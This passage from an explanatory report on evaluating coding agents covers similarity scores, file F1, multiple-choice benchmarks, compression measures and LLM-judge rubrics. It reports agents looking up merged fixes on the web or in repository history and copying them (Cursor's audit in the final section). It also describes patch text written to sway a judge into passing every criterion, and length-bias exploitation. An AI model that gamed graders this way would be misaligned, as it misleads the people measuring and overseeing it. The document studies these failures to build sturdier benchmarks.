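The faulty line differs from the developers' line by four characters, because `un` has moved from one word to another. Both lines have 22 characters, so the faulty line scores 1 − 4/22 = 0.82, which is higher than either of the two working alternatives.

Edit similarity measures how closely a model reproduces the developers' wording. This is a reasonable measure of skill when the surrounding code leaves only one or two sensible ways to finish a line. A whole bug fix can usually be written in many more sensible ways, and a model scores lower if it chooses a different one from the developers.

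### Why doing nothing can score well

Comparing whole files inflates the score, because a fix leaves most of a file alone. Suppose `larder/report.py` had 200 lines before the fix, which removed 3 and added 9. The new version has 206 lines, and 197 of them are old. Python's standard text-comparison tool, difflib, uses the formula

similarity = 2 × matching length / total length of both texts

Counted in lines, a model that returned the file untouched would score 2 × 197 / (200 + 206) = 0.97.

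*Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (Nepal, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in 203 real C and C++ functions with security holes. Repairs were scored with CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of program structure and data flow to the word matching in BLEU. An unchanged copy of the faulty function scored higher than the repairs from any of the three models. The models were small, with at most 6.7 billion parameters, and stronger ones might beat the copy, but a useful measure shouldn't give a high score to code that still has the hole.

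Nepal and colleagues also tried scoring only the edited region, which gives an unchanged copy a score of exactly zero. Some patches that only deleted code scored close to zero, but others scored considerably higher, so the researchers recommend the measure only as a quick first screen.

In *Excision Score*, Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) line up the original text, the reference version and the model's version, remove whatever all three share, and compare short word sequences in the rest. On HumanEvalFix, a set of short programs with bugs to repair, this measure's correlation with test results was 12% higher than the next-best measure's and over 21% higher than BLEU's. When they added more unchanged code around each bug, these differences grew to 20% and over 30%.

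The simplest remedy for a benchmark of recorded changes is to compare patches instead of files. Git normally prints three unchanged lines on each side of an edit, and the scoring script should remove these before the comparison. The benchmark should also report an unchanged copy's score beside the models' scores.

The choice of formula can change which of two edits counts as smaller. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures how far a model's repair departs from the buggy code it was given. In two examples, o4-mini fixed the bug with a small patch but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote entire statements. O4-mini's change was smaller by edit distance, but GPT-4.1's was smaller by CodeBLEU because long runs of the old text survived. The paper uses edit distance, counted in tokens, as its main measure.

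### Similarity as a training reward

Edit similarity became more prominent in 2025, when Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta used it to train a model by reinforcement learning in *SWE-RL*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and a reward steers it towards the better ones. Running tests for so many repositories would have taken too many resources, so the researchers gave each attempt a reward of −1 if its format was wrong, and otherwise its difflib similarity to the recorded patch, from 0 to 1.

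The method worked fairly well. Given the right files and one attempt at each task, the model solved 34.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for a version of the same base model trained to imitate worked examples. The paper's headline figure of 41.0% comes from a different procedure, which generated 500 patches per task and ran tests to help choose one.

Wei and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for exact matches. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for a model to reproduce them exactly. Exact match is therefore almost useless for scoring whole patches. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that even the similarity reward may discourage a model from exploring fixes that work equally well but look different.

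Later projects found limits to this reward. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), training on text similarity reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning, while a learned reward model improved performance but introduced more syntax errors. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a similarity score from another language model gave better results than text similarity. Text similarity scores were unreliable below 0.5, a range that can include both wrong patches and correct ones written differently. Masud and colleagues recommend using tests, where they exist, as the main reward for fixing issues, with similarity only as a supplement.

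A crude reward can still help in training if better attempts tend to score higher than worse ones. A benchmark, however, has to rank models fairly, and a score that consistently favours the developers' wording can distort the ranking. Such a score would probably also favour any model that was rewarded in training for imitating recorded patches.

### Comparing the files changed

A file-level score ignores the code and compares only the names of the edited files. It combines two fractions:

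precision = correct files named / all files named

recall = correct files named / all files the developers changed

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Larder's developers changed `report.py`, `item.py` and `export.py`. If a model names four files and two of them are right, its precision is 2/4 = 0.50, its recall is 2/3 = 0.67, and its F1 is 0.57. Naming every plausible file doesn't help much, as the second row below shows.

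| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right files and two wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| All three right files and seven wrong ones | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| A working fix in `report.py` and `export.py`, with no helper in `item.py` | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A broken edit to each of the three right files | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show the main weakness. A model that fixes both crashes without the helper function loses marks, and one that edits the right files badly gets full marks. The score measures whether a model can find the relevant code, which is a real part of the work, especially in a large repository, but it doesn't measure the quality of the edit.

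Comparing a patch with the recorded change can still help to spot incomplete work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compared agents' SWE-bench patches with the recorded changes and found that around 20% lacked some of the developers' functionality and more than 10% contained unrelated changes. A missing or extra file is an easily detected sign of either problem, but it isn't proof, because the task description may never have asked for the missing part.

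Builders should calculate F1 for each task and then average the results, and should publish average precision and recall as well. The average F1 can be lower than both of the other averages, because a task with low precision or low recall gets a low F1 even if the other is high. With minimal descriptions of the DragonFly tasks, for example, Sun and colleagues report an average precision of 0.369, recall of 0.298 and F1 of 0.295 for Claude Opus 4.6. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall would give 0.33 and hide the tasks where one of them was low.

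### Choosing the real patch from several

In a multiple-choice question, the model receives a bug report and several patches and must pick the patch that fixed the bug. It writes no code, so grading takes a single comparison between its choice and the recorded fix.

Rootly AI Labs' *Environment-Free Coding Benchmark* (2025) is a suite of 5,512 questions from GitHub pull requests. According to its project page, two of its five tasks are multiple choice and ask the model to choose a patch, while the other three use a judging model.

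The multiple-choice format comes from *GMCQ-benchmark* (2025), an earlier project by the same group, Rootly AI Labs. Each question shows the title and description of a bug report and four pull requests, with their file names and patches but no other code. One pull request closed the report, and the other three closed different issues in the same repository.

Guessing gets a quarter of these questions right, so it helps to rescale the score. With k options,

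corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

On this first version, o4-mini scored 0.927, or (0.927 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.90 after correction for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.341, or 0.12 after correction. Most of the published scores are consistent with a set of only 82 questions, so o4-mini probably answered just one more question correctly than o3, which scored 0.915.

High scores don't show that a model understood the code, because unrelated patches are easy to rule out. Suppose a bug report describes a crash in Larder's expiry report, and the wrong options change the barcode scanner, the shopping list and the login page. Only the right patch edits `report.py` and mentions `expiry`, so a short program that counts shared words could pick it. The project lists results only for language models, not for a program like this.

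Scores also depend on how a question presents the patches. The suite has an easy version and a hard one, in which the patches show both additions and removals. Rootly AI Labs found that o4-mini scored 0.892 on the easy version and 0.868 on the hard one, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.803 to 0.476, widening the gap between the models from 9 points to 39.

Better wrong options would come from changes to the same files, or from an earlier draft of the same pull request. Larder's first draft fixed the report but not the export, so a model would have to read the code to reject it. A script can also damage the real patch, for example by reversing the order of the two lists, but this creates new cues to the answer. If all three wrong options are altered copies of the right one, a model can find the right one by picking the patch that most resembles the others.

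A builder can check for such cues by running the questions without the bug report. A model that still scores clearly above 25% is using something other than the link between the report and the patch. The builder should also run the word-counting program and shuffle the order of the options.

Even with good wrong options, the score measures reading rather than writing. Many people can recognise a correct fix that they couldn't have written.

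### Measuring how well a model predicts new code

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives high probabilities to the tokens that developers actually wrote, it has learned a lot about how people write code. The usual measure is bits per character:

bits per character = sum of −log₂(probability of each token) / number of characters

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model splits `return dated + undated` into four tokens and assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. These correspond to 1, 3, 2 and 1 bits. The line has 22 characters, so the score is 7/22 ≈ 0.32 bits per character. Dividing by characters rather than tokens allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

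Bits per character also measures how small a file the model could compress the text into, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They tested whether it predicts ability and found that, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, average scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93. For coding, they used 98 million characters of recent GitHub code, mostly Python, and the correlation was about −0.95.

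Later evidence supports a strong link between compression and coding scores, but not a linear one. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They then added more programming languages and types of task, and gave each model a short extra round of training so that badly formatted answers would not distort the scores. The results fit a logarithmic curve, with a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the coding score. The curve's typical error was about half that of a straight line.

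The link was weaker for individual tasks than for the average across all tasks, and results for repairing code were especially scattered. Many recorded changes are repairs, so this matters for a benchmark built from them.

Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* applies the method to text that is usually one or two weeks old, including new GitHub projects. In late November 2026, Gemma 4 31B led overall and could compress new Python code to 4.73% of its original size, or about 0.38 bits per character. A good score on code doesn't imply a good score elsewhere. Spark-X2.6-4B, with about an eighth as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B, reached 4.92% on Python but was well behind on most other kinds of text.

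Xuyang and colleagues took code only from repositories created between May and November 2024. New projects can still contain old code, so they also used a program to remove near copies. *LLM-Compressive: Longitudinal Evaluation of LLMs via Data Compression* compares scores on text from every month between 2017 and 2024, and treats worse compression of newer text as a sign of overfitting. This check is useful, but newer text might be harder to predict.

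The method needs the probability that a model assigns to text it didn't write. Anyone who can run an open model can get these probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model typically return only the text it generates, sometimes with probabilities for that text, so the method can't be used on many of the leading commercial models.

Both Huang and colleagues and Uncheatable Eval also compare only base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. That training makes a model good at answering requests but less suited to predicting arbitrary text. All the coding agents people use have had this training.

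A builder could adapt the score to recorded changes by giving the model the base commit and the description, then measuring how well it predicts the developers' patch. But a model that would have written a different, equally good fix might give the developers' patch a low probability. The score also doesn't measure anything an agent does besides predicting text, such as searching the repository and correcting its own mistakes.

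A single patch is probably too short for a reliable result. Huang and colleagues found that the link to benchmark scores stabilized at around 3 million characters, although they tested this on web text rather than code. At 34 lines per patch and 35 characters per line, reaching that length would take about 2,500 patches.

### Why these scores reward copying

Scores based on the recorded change are higher for a model that has memorised the fix than for one that generated it without having memorised it, whereas a test suite gives both full marks if the fix works. The table reuses the examples from Larder and assumes that a model that has memorised the line assigns each of the line's four tokens a probability of 0.99.

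| Score | Without the answer | With the answer memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, for a working fix | 1 | 1 |
| Edit similarity, for the working line that uses `chain` | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| File F1, for the working fix without a helper | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Bits per character (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.003 |

In multiple-choice benchmarks, the effect of having seen patches in training depends on where the wrong options come from. If every option is a real merged patch, a model may have seen all four in training, so it gains only by remembering which patch belongs to which report. If a script made the wrong options, only the right one was ever public, and a model could pick it because it was in the training data.

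The size of the advantage depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model has a probability p of fixing a task without help, and its patches have an average similarity of s. Memorising the answer then raises its expected score on that task by

1 − p with tests, or 1 − s with edit similarity

For a strong model with p = 0.9 and s = 0.5, copying gains 0.1 per task with tests and 0.5 with similarity. If the model had memorised 20 tasks out of 100, its score would rise by 2 points with tests and by 10 with similarity. For a weak model with p = 0.2 and s = 0.3, copying would gain slightly more with tests (0.8 against 0.7). These figures are invented, but leading models now solve most tasks of this kind, so the strong model is the more realistic case.

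A November 2025 post on the SWE-bench website shows how often submissions match the recorded change. The script written for the post removes added comments, ignores any file the developers didn't edit, and then looks for each block of the recorded change in the submitted patch. A submission counts as a match only if it contains every block word for word.

On SWE-bench Verified, the average submission exactly matched the recorded change on 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 out of 500. The highest rate was 13% after the author excluded one outlier. The average was 4% on SWE-bench Lite and 2.45% on the full benchmark.

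These rates are a poor measure of memorisation, though. A one-line fix may have only one obvious form, so two people could write it independently. The script also misses near copies, so it would probably not count GPT-5.2's recalled Django fix, which has a misplaced condition, as a match.

The outlier, a submission from an agent called Honeycomb, matched on 78.7% of the Verified tasks. Its file held 2,236 patches instead of 500, and almost all the matches were among the extra ones. Only 16 of the 500 patches that counted matched. The most likely explanation is that someone had included the recorded changes by mistake.

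The SWE-bench team now plans to ask for an explanation whenever more than 20% of a submission's patches match the recorded changes. A high match rate can signal copying there because SWE-bench scores patches with tests, so the match rate provides separate information. If the score were edit similarity, it would measure nearly the same thing as the match rate, and an excellent model would look much like one that had copied.

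A builder who uses these formulas therefore has to keep the recorded change out of the training data and prevent the model from accessing it during the run. A leak that barely changes a test-based score could determine how models rank under these formulas. A judging model can give full credit to a different but valid fix, which reduces the advantage of copying, though a copied fix would still pass.

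## Scoring with a model as judge

A language model can read a patch and decide whether it does what the description asks. It sometimes accepts a wrong fix that looks convincing, and how often depends a lot on what else it can read.

### Three ways to set up the judge

In the simplest setup, the judge sees only the description and the patch. This takes one model call per patch and requires neither the repository nor the recorded change. However, the judge can't check any code outside the patch. If a patch to Larder uses an existing function to compare dates, the judge has to guess how that function handles a missing date.

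In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested this arrangement on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three models judged patches from 35 versions of a simple coding agent, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. The table gives the median across the 35 versions.

| Judge | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
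| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

Some of the failing patches that the judges accepted were probably correct, because the tests reject some valid patches. The judges accepted failing patches much more often on tasks that few other agents solved, where faulty tests would be most common. But tests rarely rejected valid patches in METR's check, so the judges were probably wrong in most of these cases.

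The errors also depended on the agent, which matters more for a ranking. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failing patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. This can exaggerate a new version's lead. When one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent moved to a higher-effort set-up, its test score fell by 0.4 points, but its scores from two of the judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. Li also tried correcting each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version, but the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

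A second arrangement also shows the judge the recorded change, so it has a working solution to compare with. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to do this. The model reads the description and both patches, writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect, and sends agents to search the repository for answers before giving a score. It was trained on test-graded patches from 3,700 issues, so training the judge required tests even though scoring with it does not.

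Zeng and colleagues measured the judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their judge reached 0.81 on patches from SWE-bench Verified and 0.72 on a second, multilingual set. GPT-5.4, without the training or the search, reached 0.76 and 0.60.

A judge that sees the recorded change may treat the developers' choices as requirements. It might mark down a working Larder patch for lacking the `has_expiry` helper. If the developers had forgotten the spreadsheet export, it might also excuse a patch that omits it. Letting the judge search the repository can reduce the first error. In one example, a matplotlib patch passed the tests but put the fix in a single expression, where the developers had used a helper variable. The patch scored 0.47 on text similarity, 0.04 with an older trained judge, and 0.996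 with the new judge.

In the third arrangement, an agent studies the repository and writes a rubric before anyone submits a patch. The judge then only has to decide whether a patch meets each criterion. This requires one agent run per task and one model call per patch. Some of its errors come from the rubric. A missing criterion lets the same fault through for every model, and an overly specific criterion penalises valid alternatives.

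Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* and compared it with methods closely related to the other two. They had Qwen3-Coder write 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, then used each method to choose the best one.

| Method of choosing | Chosen patches that pass the tests |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
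| Judge with the description and patch | 50.2% |
| Judge comparing each patch with another model's solution | 49.6% |
| Judge marking a rubric | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 65.6% |

The rubric also did best on patches from a weaker model, beating the next best method by 3.5 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the second arrangement, because the reference was another model's attempt and may have been wrong, while a recorded change has at least satisfied the developers. Access to the repository also helped, since results fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and 4.0 for the weaker model when the same model wrote rubrics from the description alone.

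### How a repository-grounded rubric works

Choosing the best of 16 patches requires only that better patches get higher scores on the same task. A benchmark also has to compare models across many tasks. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted the method for this purpose. For each task, they

1. copy the base commit into a new folder without its version history, so that the agent can't look up the recorded change,
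2. work out how many criteria to request,
3. have an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 explore the code and write the criteria, each with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential),
4. show GPT-5.4 the description, a patch and the criteria, and have it mark each criterion as met or not,
5. calculate the score.

The judge has no tools and can't see the repository or the weights. The number of criteria depends on the size of the recorded change:

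number of criteria = 8 + changed lines / 12, rounded, with a maximum of 60

The recorded change affects the rubric only through its size, which sets a rough target for the number of criteria. The agent gets this target but never sees the developers' code. Larder's fix added and removed 24 lines in total, so the target is 8 + 24/12 = 10 criteria.

The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets:

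score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a model's patch fixes both of Larder's crashes but puts undated items first in the spreadsheet export. Its marks might look like this:

| Area | Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The expiry report handles items with no date | 3 | Yes |
| Requirements | The spreadsheet export handles items with no date | 3 | Yes |
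| Requirements | The report lists undated items after all the others | 3 | Yes |
| Requirements | The export lists undated items after all the others | 3 | No |
| Behaviour | Dated items stay in date order | 2 | Yes |
| Behaviour | No item receives an invented date | 2 | Yes |
| Scope of the edit | The patch changes only related code | 1 | Yes |
| Scope of the edit | The patch adds a test with an undated item | 1 | No |
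| Side effects | Existing tests stay as strict as before | 1 | Yes |
| Side effects | The patch adds no outside library | 1 | Yes |

The weights total 20 and the two missed criteria are worth 4, so the score is 16/20 = 0.80. A good test suite would have failed this patch. The rubric score is an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the task's requirements, weighted by importance, and isn't the percentage of the task completed. Gerek and colleagues set no pass mark, but a benchmark builder could require a patch to meet every criterion of weight 3, which this one doesn't.

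None of the criteria mentions `has_expiry`. The instructions tell the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution can meet, and to give tests and documentation a weight of 1 at most. The developers' fix would score 0.95 on this rubric because it adds no test.

Tests had some influence on the method, because an automatic search program refined the prompts using test results from 185 tasks. The prompts are public, so a builder can reuse them without having any tests.

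The median cost was $0.25 per rubric and about half a cent per judgement. At those prices, a 500-task benchmark would cost about $125 to set up and under $3 for each model it scores.

### Comparing rubric scores with test results

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted to SWE-bench Verified between June 2024 and December 2025. About half had passed the tests. The average score was 0.836 for passing patches and 0.513 for failing ones.

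Their main measure is per-task AUROC, the AUC described above calculated separately for each task. Suppose two passing patches for a task score 0.95 and 0.80, and two failing ones score 0.85 and 0.40. There are four ways to pair a passing patch with a failing one, and the passing patch scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

The mean over the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches was 0.826 (95% interval 0.805 to 0.847). The rubric put every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of these tasks, but did no better than chance on 9%. The mean was slightly higher, 0.838, on tasks the search program hadn't used to refine the instructions, so tuning didn't inflate the result.

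Individual scores can be badly wrong. Of the failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one.

Sometimes the tests were at fault. A Django issue reported a crash when someone entered an impossibly large year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended the existing error handling to cover it, and nine of their patches scored 1.0. All failed because the tests required the exact text `0-0-0`, which the issue never mentions. The developers' own change scored only 0.77 on this rubric.

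The recorded changes averaged 0.814 across all 500 tasks, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. Some of the low-scoring changes probably fall short of the description, but scores this low also suggest that the rubrics contain unnecessary criteria or that the judge makes mistakes.

Gerek and colleagues also ranked the fifteen systems using only their failing patches. This ranking nearly matched the ranking by share of tasks solved, with a rank correlation of 0.968, where 1 means the order is identical. They take this as a sign that the score captures differences that a pass-or-fail result misses, such as how close a failed attempt came.

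But Li found a very similar pattern, in which judges accepted more failing patches from stronger agents, and treated it as an error. Both explanations are probably partly right. Failing patches that passed some of the tests for the new behaviour averaged 0.719, and those that passed none averaged 0.474, so the score reflects real progress. But the correlation was just as high among patches that passed none of those tests, and for those patches the test results can't show whether the stronger systems' work was better.

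This matters most when comparing the best models. The gap in rubric score between a system's passing and failing patches was 0.480 for the weakest system and only 0.062 for the strongest, which was built on Claude Opus 4.5 and solved 79.2% of the tasks it attempted. Some of the strongest system's failures may have been correct patches that faulty tests rejected. Even so, rubric scores may barely separate good patches from bad ones from today's strongest models.

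### Variation between rubrics

Gerek and colleagues tested how repeatable the scores are, using four patches for each of 100 tasks. They had the judge score every patch five times with the same rubric, and generated three separate rubrics for each task. The standard deviation was 0.020 between judgements and 0.081 between rubrics, about four times as much.

A patch that scores 0.80 on one rubric could therefore easily score 0.70 on another. Every model in a comparison needs to be scored with the same set of rubrics, so a builder who regenerates them has to score all the models again. Averages over many tasks vary less, and the mean AUROC stayed between 0.818 and 0.842 across the three sets of rubrics. Writing three rubrics per task and averaging the scores would cost about 50 cents more per task and should cut the variation between rubrics by roughly 40%.

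### Checking for memorised answers

Even with the repository history removed, the model that writes the rubric may have memorized the recorded change during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is newer than every task in SWE-bench Verified, so it might write criteria that describe the developers' fix, and the rubric would then give higher scores to patches that resemble that fix.

Gerek and colleagues tested for this by dividing the passing patches into those written like the recorded change and those written differently. They broke the added lines of each recorded change into overlapping sequences of three tokens, ignoring variable names, and classed a patch as similar if it contained at least half of these sequences. They then compared each group with the failing patches for the same tasks.

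| Passing patches | Mean per-task AUROC |
|---|---|
| Written like the recorded change | 0.872 |
| Written differently | 0.763 |

If the rubrics could identify only the developers' code, the second figure would be close to 0.5. The rubrics can therefore identify correct patches that take a different form, but they favour patches that resemble the recorded change. Patches written in a similar way to that change also scored about 0.1 higher on average. A model that copies or remembers the fix gains from this, though probably much less than from a similarity formula.

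The check can't show whether the advantage comes from memory. An agent that reads the code carefully may predict the developers' fix and write criteria that match it. A benchmark of recent changes can settle this by applying its date limit to the rubric writer and the judge as well as to the models under test.

### Structural checks in PACE-Bench

Another way to reduce errors is to leave less to the judge. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, present PACE-Bench, a set of 43 tasks from development work at Alibaba. The tasks are large, with a median recorded change of 1,465 lines in 15 files. Between them they have 750 criteria, each of which goes through up to three stages:

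1. A program checks any explicit structural requirement. It can fail a criterion if the patch clearly violates the requirement, but it can't pass one.
2. A program traces which functions call which, and collects the changed code relevant to the criterion and its connections to the rest of the project.
3. A model judges each condition from this evidence and has to cite it. It doesn't see the weights or the recorded change.

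Suppose Larder's description had required a command-line option called `--undated-last`. The first stage would fail any patch that didn't define the option. The second would check whether the option reaches the code that sorts the items, which a judge could easily miss in a long patch.

A fixed rule then combines the judgements. Each criterion earns 1 if the patch covers it, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 0 if it misses it:

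score = 100 × sum of (weight × credit) / sum of weights

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of judging the same patches with verdicts that three technical reviewers had agreed on.

| Method | Agreement with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 95.2% |
| The judge reads the whole patch instead of selected evidence | 87.7% |
| The judge gives one verdict per criterion instead of marking each condition | 76.3% |
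| An agent searches the repository by itself, with the same criteria | 78.0% |
| A plain judge | 77.6% |

The 95.2% is probably too high, because the reviewers were checking verdicts and evidence they had already been shown. The comparison still suggests that a judge works better when it is given narrow questions and the relevant code. It also shows that letting an agent search freely is a poor substitute.

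Almost all the credit in PACE-Bench still depends on a model's judgement, because the structural check can only take credit away. Experts also reviewed all 750 criteria, which two automatic passes had drafted, one from the requirements and one from the recorded change. A builder who wants no human labelling can't copy the expert review, but can add the first two stages to a rubric if suitable tools exist for the programming language.

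### Sensitivity to order, length and presentation

Judges that compare two answers side by side often favour one position. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that answer order caused an accuracy gap of 8–24% in general-purpose commercial models and 10–45% in models trained as judges. Reward models, which score answers one at a time, showed no gap. Scoring each patch separately, as Gerek and colleagues do, avoids the problem. The order of the criteria might still affect the scores, which a benchmark builder can test by shuffling the criteria on a sample of tasks.

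Length bias is harder to deal with. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists a preference for certain lengths among the known biases of judges in software engineering, and *The Verification Horizon* reports that models learned to exploit length when a judge read only the code of their web pages. Yes-or-no criteria help because extra code doesn't raise the score once a criterion is met. Criteria about the scope of the edit also penalise padding.

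Even with a rubric, the way a patch is presented can still affect its score. One Django task needed a single new setting, and twelve systems made functionally the same change. Of the four patches that did nothing else, three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Of the eight that also changed documentation or other files, six scored 0.24 or less, although the setting itself should have earned the same marks every time. Gerek and colleagues also cite *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), in which even the strongest judge changed some correct verdicts when code was rewritten without changing its behaviour. Judging each patch several times reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

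### Preference for a model's own family

A judge might favour code from its own model family, perhaps because the style is familiar, but the evidence is mixed. Li checked judges of web-browsing agents against human experts' verdicts. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failed attempts 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only three of the 14 same-family comparisons showed a clear difference, and those three were not all in the same direction. In PACE-Bench, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked itself fifth among the eight main models. That rules out extreme favouritism but not a smaller bias, since a neutral judge might have ranked it lower.

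Gerek and colleagues use different model families to write the rubrics and to judge, which prevents one family from controlling both. A comparison between Claude and GPT models still isn't neutral, because each shares a family with either the rubric writer or the judge. The better remedy is to have a judge from a third company mark the same patches with the same rubrics. If the order of two models depends on the judge, the benchmark hasn't shown which one is better.

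### Text in a patch that sways the judge

A patch can contain comments, documentation and messages as well as working code. This text might include a false statement that a function handles missing dates, or an instruction to the grader to mark every criterion as met. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that leading instructions can manipulate models in this way.

An agent's ordinary self-praise may influence judges less than one would expect. In a randomised experiment by Li, also showing judges the agent's closing message about its own work did not make them accept more failing patches. But those agents weren't trying to deceive a judge, and a model trained against one might write more persuasive text.

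Two precautions take little effort. The judge should see only the final patch and not the agent's reasoning. *Agentic Rubrics* adopts this rule because earlier work found that the reasoning could sway verdicts. The builder can also remove comments from a copy of each patch, have the judge score both versions, and read the patches whose two scores differ most. Misleading names or text inside the program itself can still mislead the judge, because the judge needs to read the program.

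### Defects that appear only when code runs

A judge can miss a fault that would stop the program immediately. One patch to Astropy, the astronomy library, made the requested change but left a stray piece of a function header in another file. Python couldn't load the package, so the patch failed its tests. It still scored 0.943 on the rubric, because the criteria covered the requested behaviour but not whether the files were valid Python.

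A syntax checker would have caught this error without the project being installed, and the same checker works for every repository in a given language. A test-free benchmark should run one on every changed file and give a score of zero to any patch that introduces a syntax error. Type checkers and similar tools can find some other errors, such as calls with the wrong number of arguments, but many of these tools need the project's dependencies.

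Other faults appear only with certain inputs, library versions or amounts of data. The judge may notice some of them by reasoning about the code, but it cannot be relied on to catch them all. When such behaviour is central to a task, the builder should grade the task with tests or leave it out.

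## Keeping the answer out of reach during the run

An agent that can run commands may find the recorded change while it works, however new the task is and however the patch is scored. The argument for hiding the answer has three steps:

1. During a run, a model can gain by cheating only if it gets hold of the answer, or of something that fixes the score, such as a rubric or a grading program.
2. It can get hold of these only if they are reachable from where it works.
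3. If the builder puts both out of reach, solving the task is the main way left to score.

The first step covers only cheating that needs outside material. A model can also reproduce a fix it memorised in training, or guess what a grader rewards without seeing the grader. The conclusion is therefore about the main way to score, not the only way.

The second step is hard to dispute, but an agent can reach more than a builder might expect. If Larder's developers publish it as a package, every release since October contains the fix. A web search tool may run on the AI company's own servers, so blocking network access on the agent's machine doesn't disable it. The third step therefore depends on finding every route to the answer. Nobody can prove that they have found them all, but several groups have measured how scores change when they close the known ones.

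### What looking up answers does to a score

Suppose model A can solve 60 of 100 tasks. When it gets stuck it looks for the answer, and it finds half of the other 40. It scores 80 in an open environment and 60 in a sealed one. In general,

open score = p + r × (1 − p)

where p is the share of tasks that the model solves unaided and r is the share of the remaining tasks whose answers it retrieves.

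| Model | Solved unaided | Retrieved | Open score | Sealed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 of the other 40 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 3 of the other 30 | 73 | 70 |

Model B is the better programmer but comes second in the open environment, so nobody could identify the better programmer from the open scores alone. With the open and sealed scores, a builder can calculate r as (open − sealed) / (1 − sealed), which gives 0.5 for model A and 0.1 for model B.

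These figures assume a pass-or-fail grader. A closeness formula would reward the copying even more.

### Cursor's study

The best-known measurement comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an audit in which a model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the task description and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the fix in the repository's later history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

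Cursor then reran the tasks with the history removed and web access blocked, except to a short list of sites that supply software packages. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Open | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
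| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the older model, lost less than one point on each benchmark. The loss depended on effort as well as the model's age. On the multilingual tasks, Opus 4.8 lost 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 to 9 at the two highest.

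The agent looked up the answer in 63% of its successes, or about 55 of every 100 tasks. The score fell by only 14 points, so the agent could apparently have solved about three quarters of those 55 without looking up the answer.

The formula above also explains why Composer fell further than Opus. Composer had more unsolved tasks for which a found answer would help. It wasn't better at finding answers, since r on SWE-Bench Pro comes to 0.45 for Composer and 0.52 for Opus.

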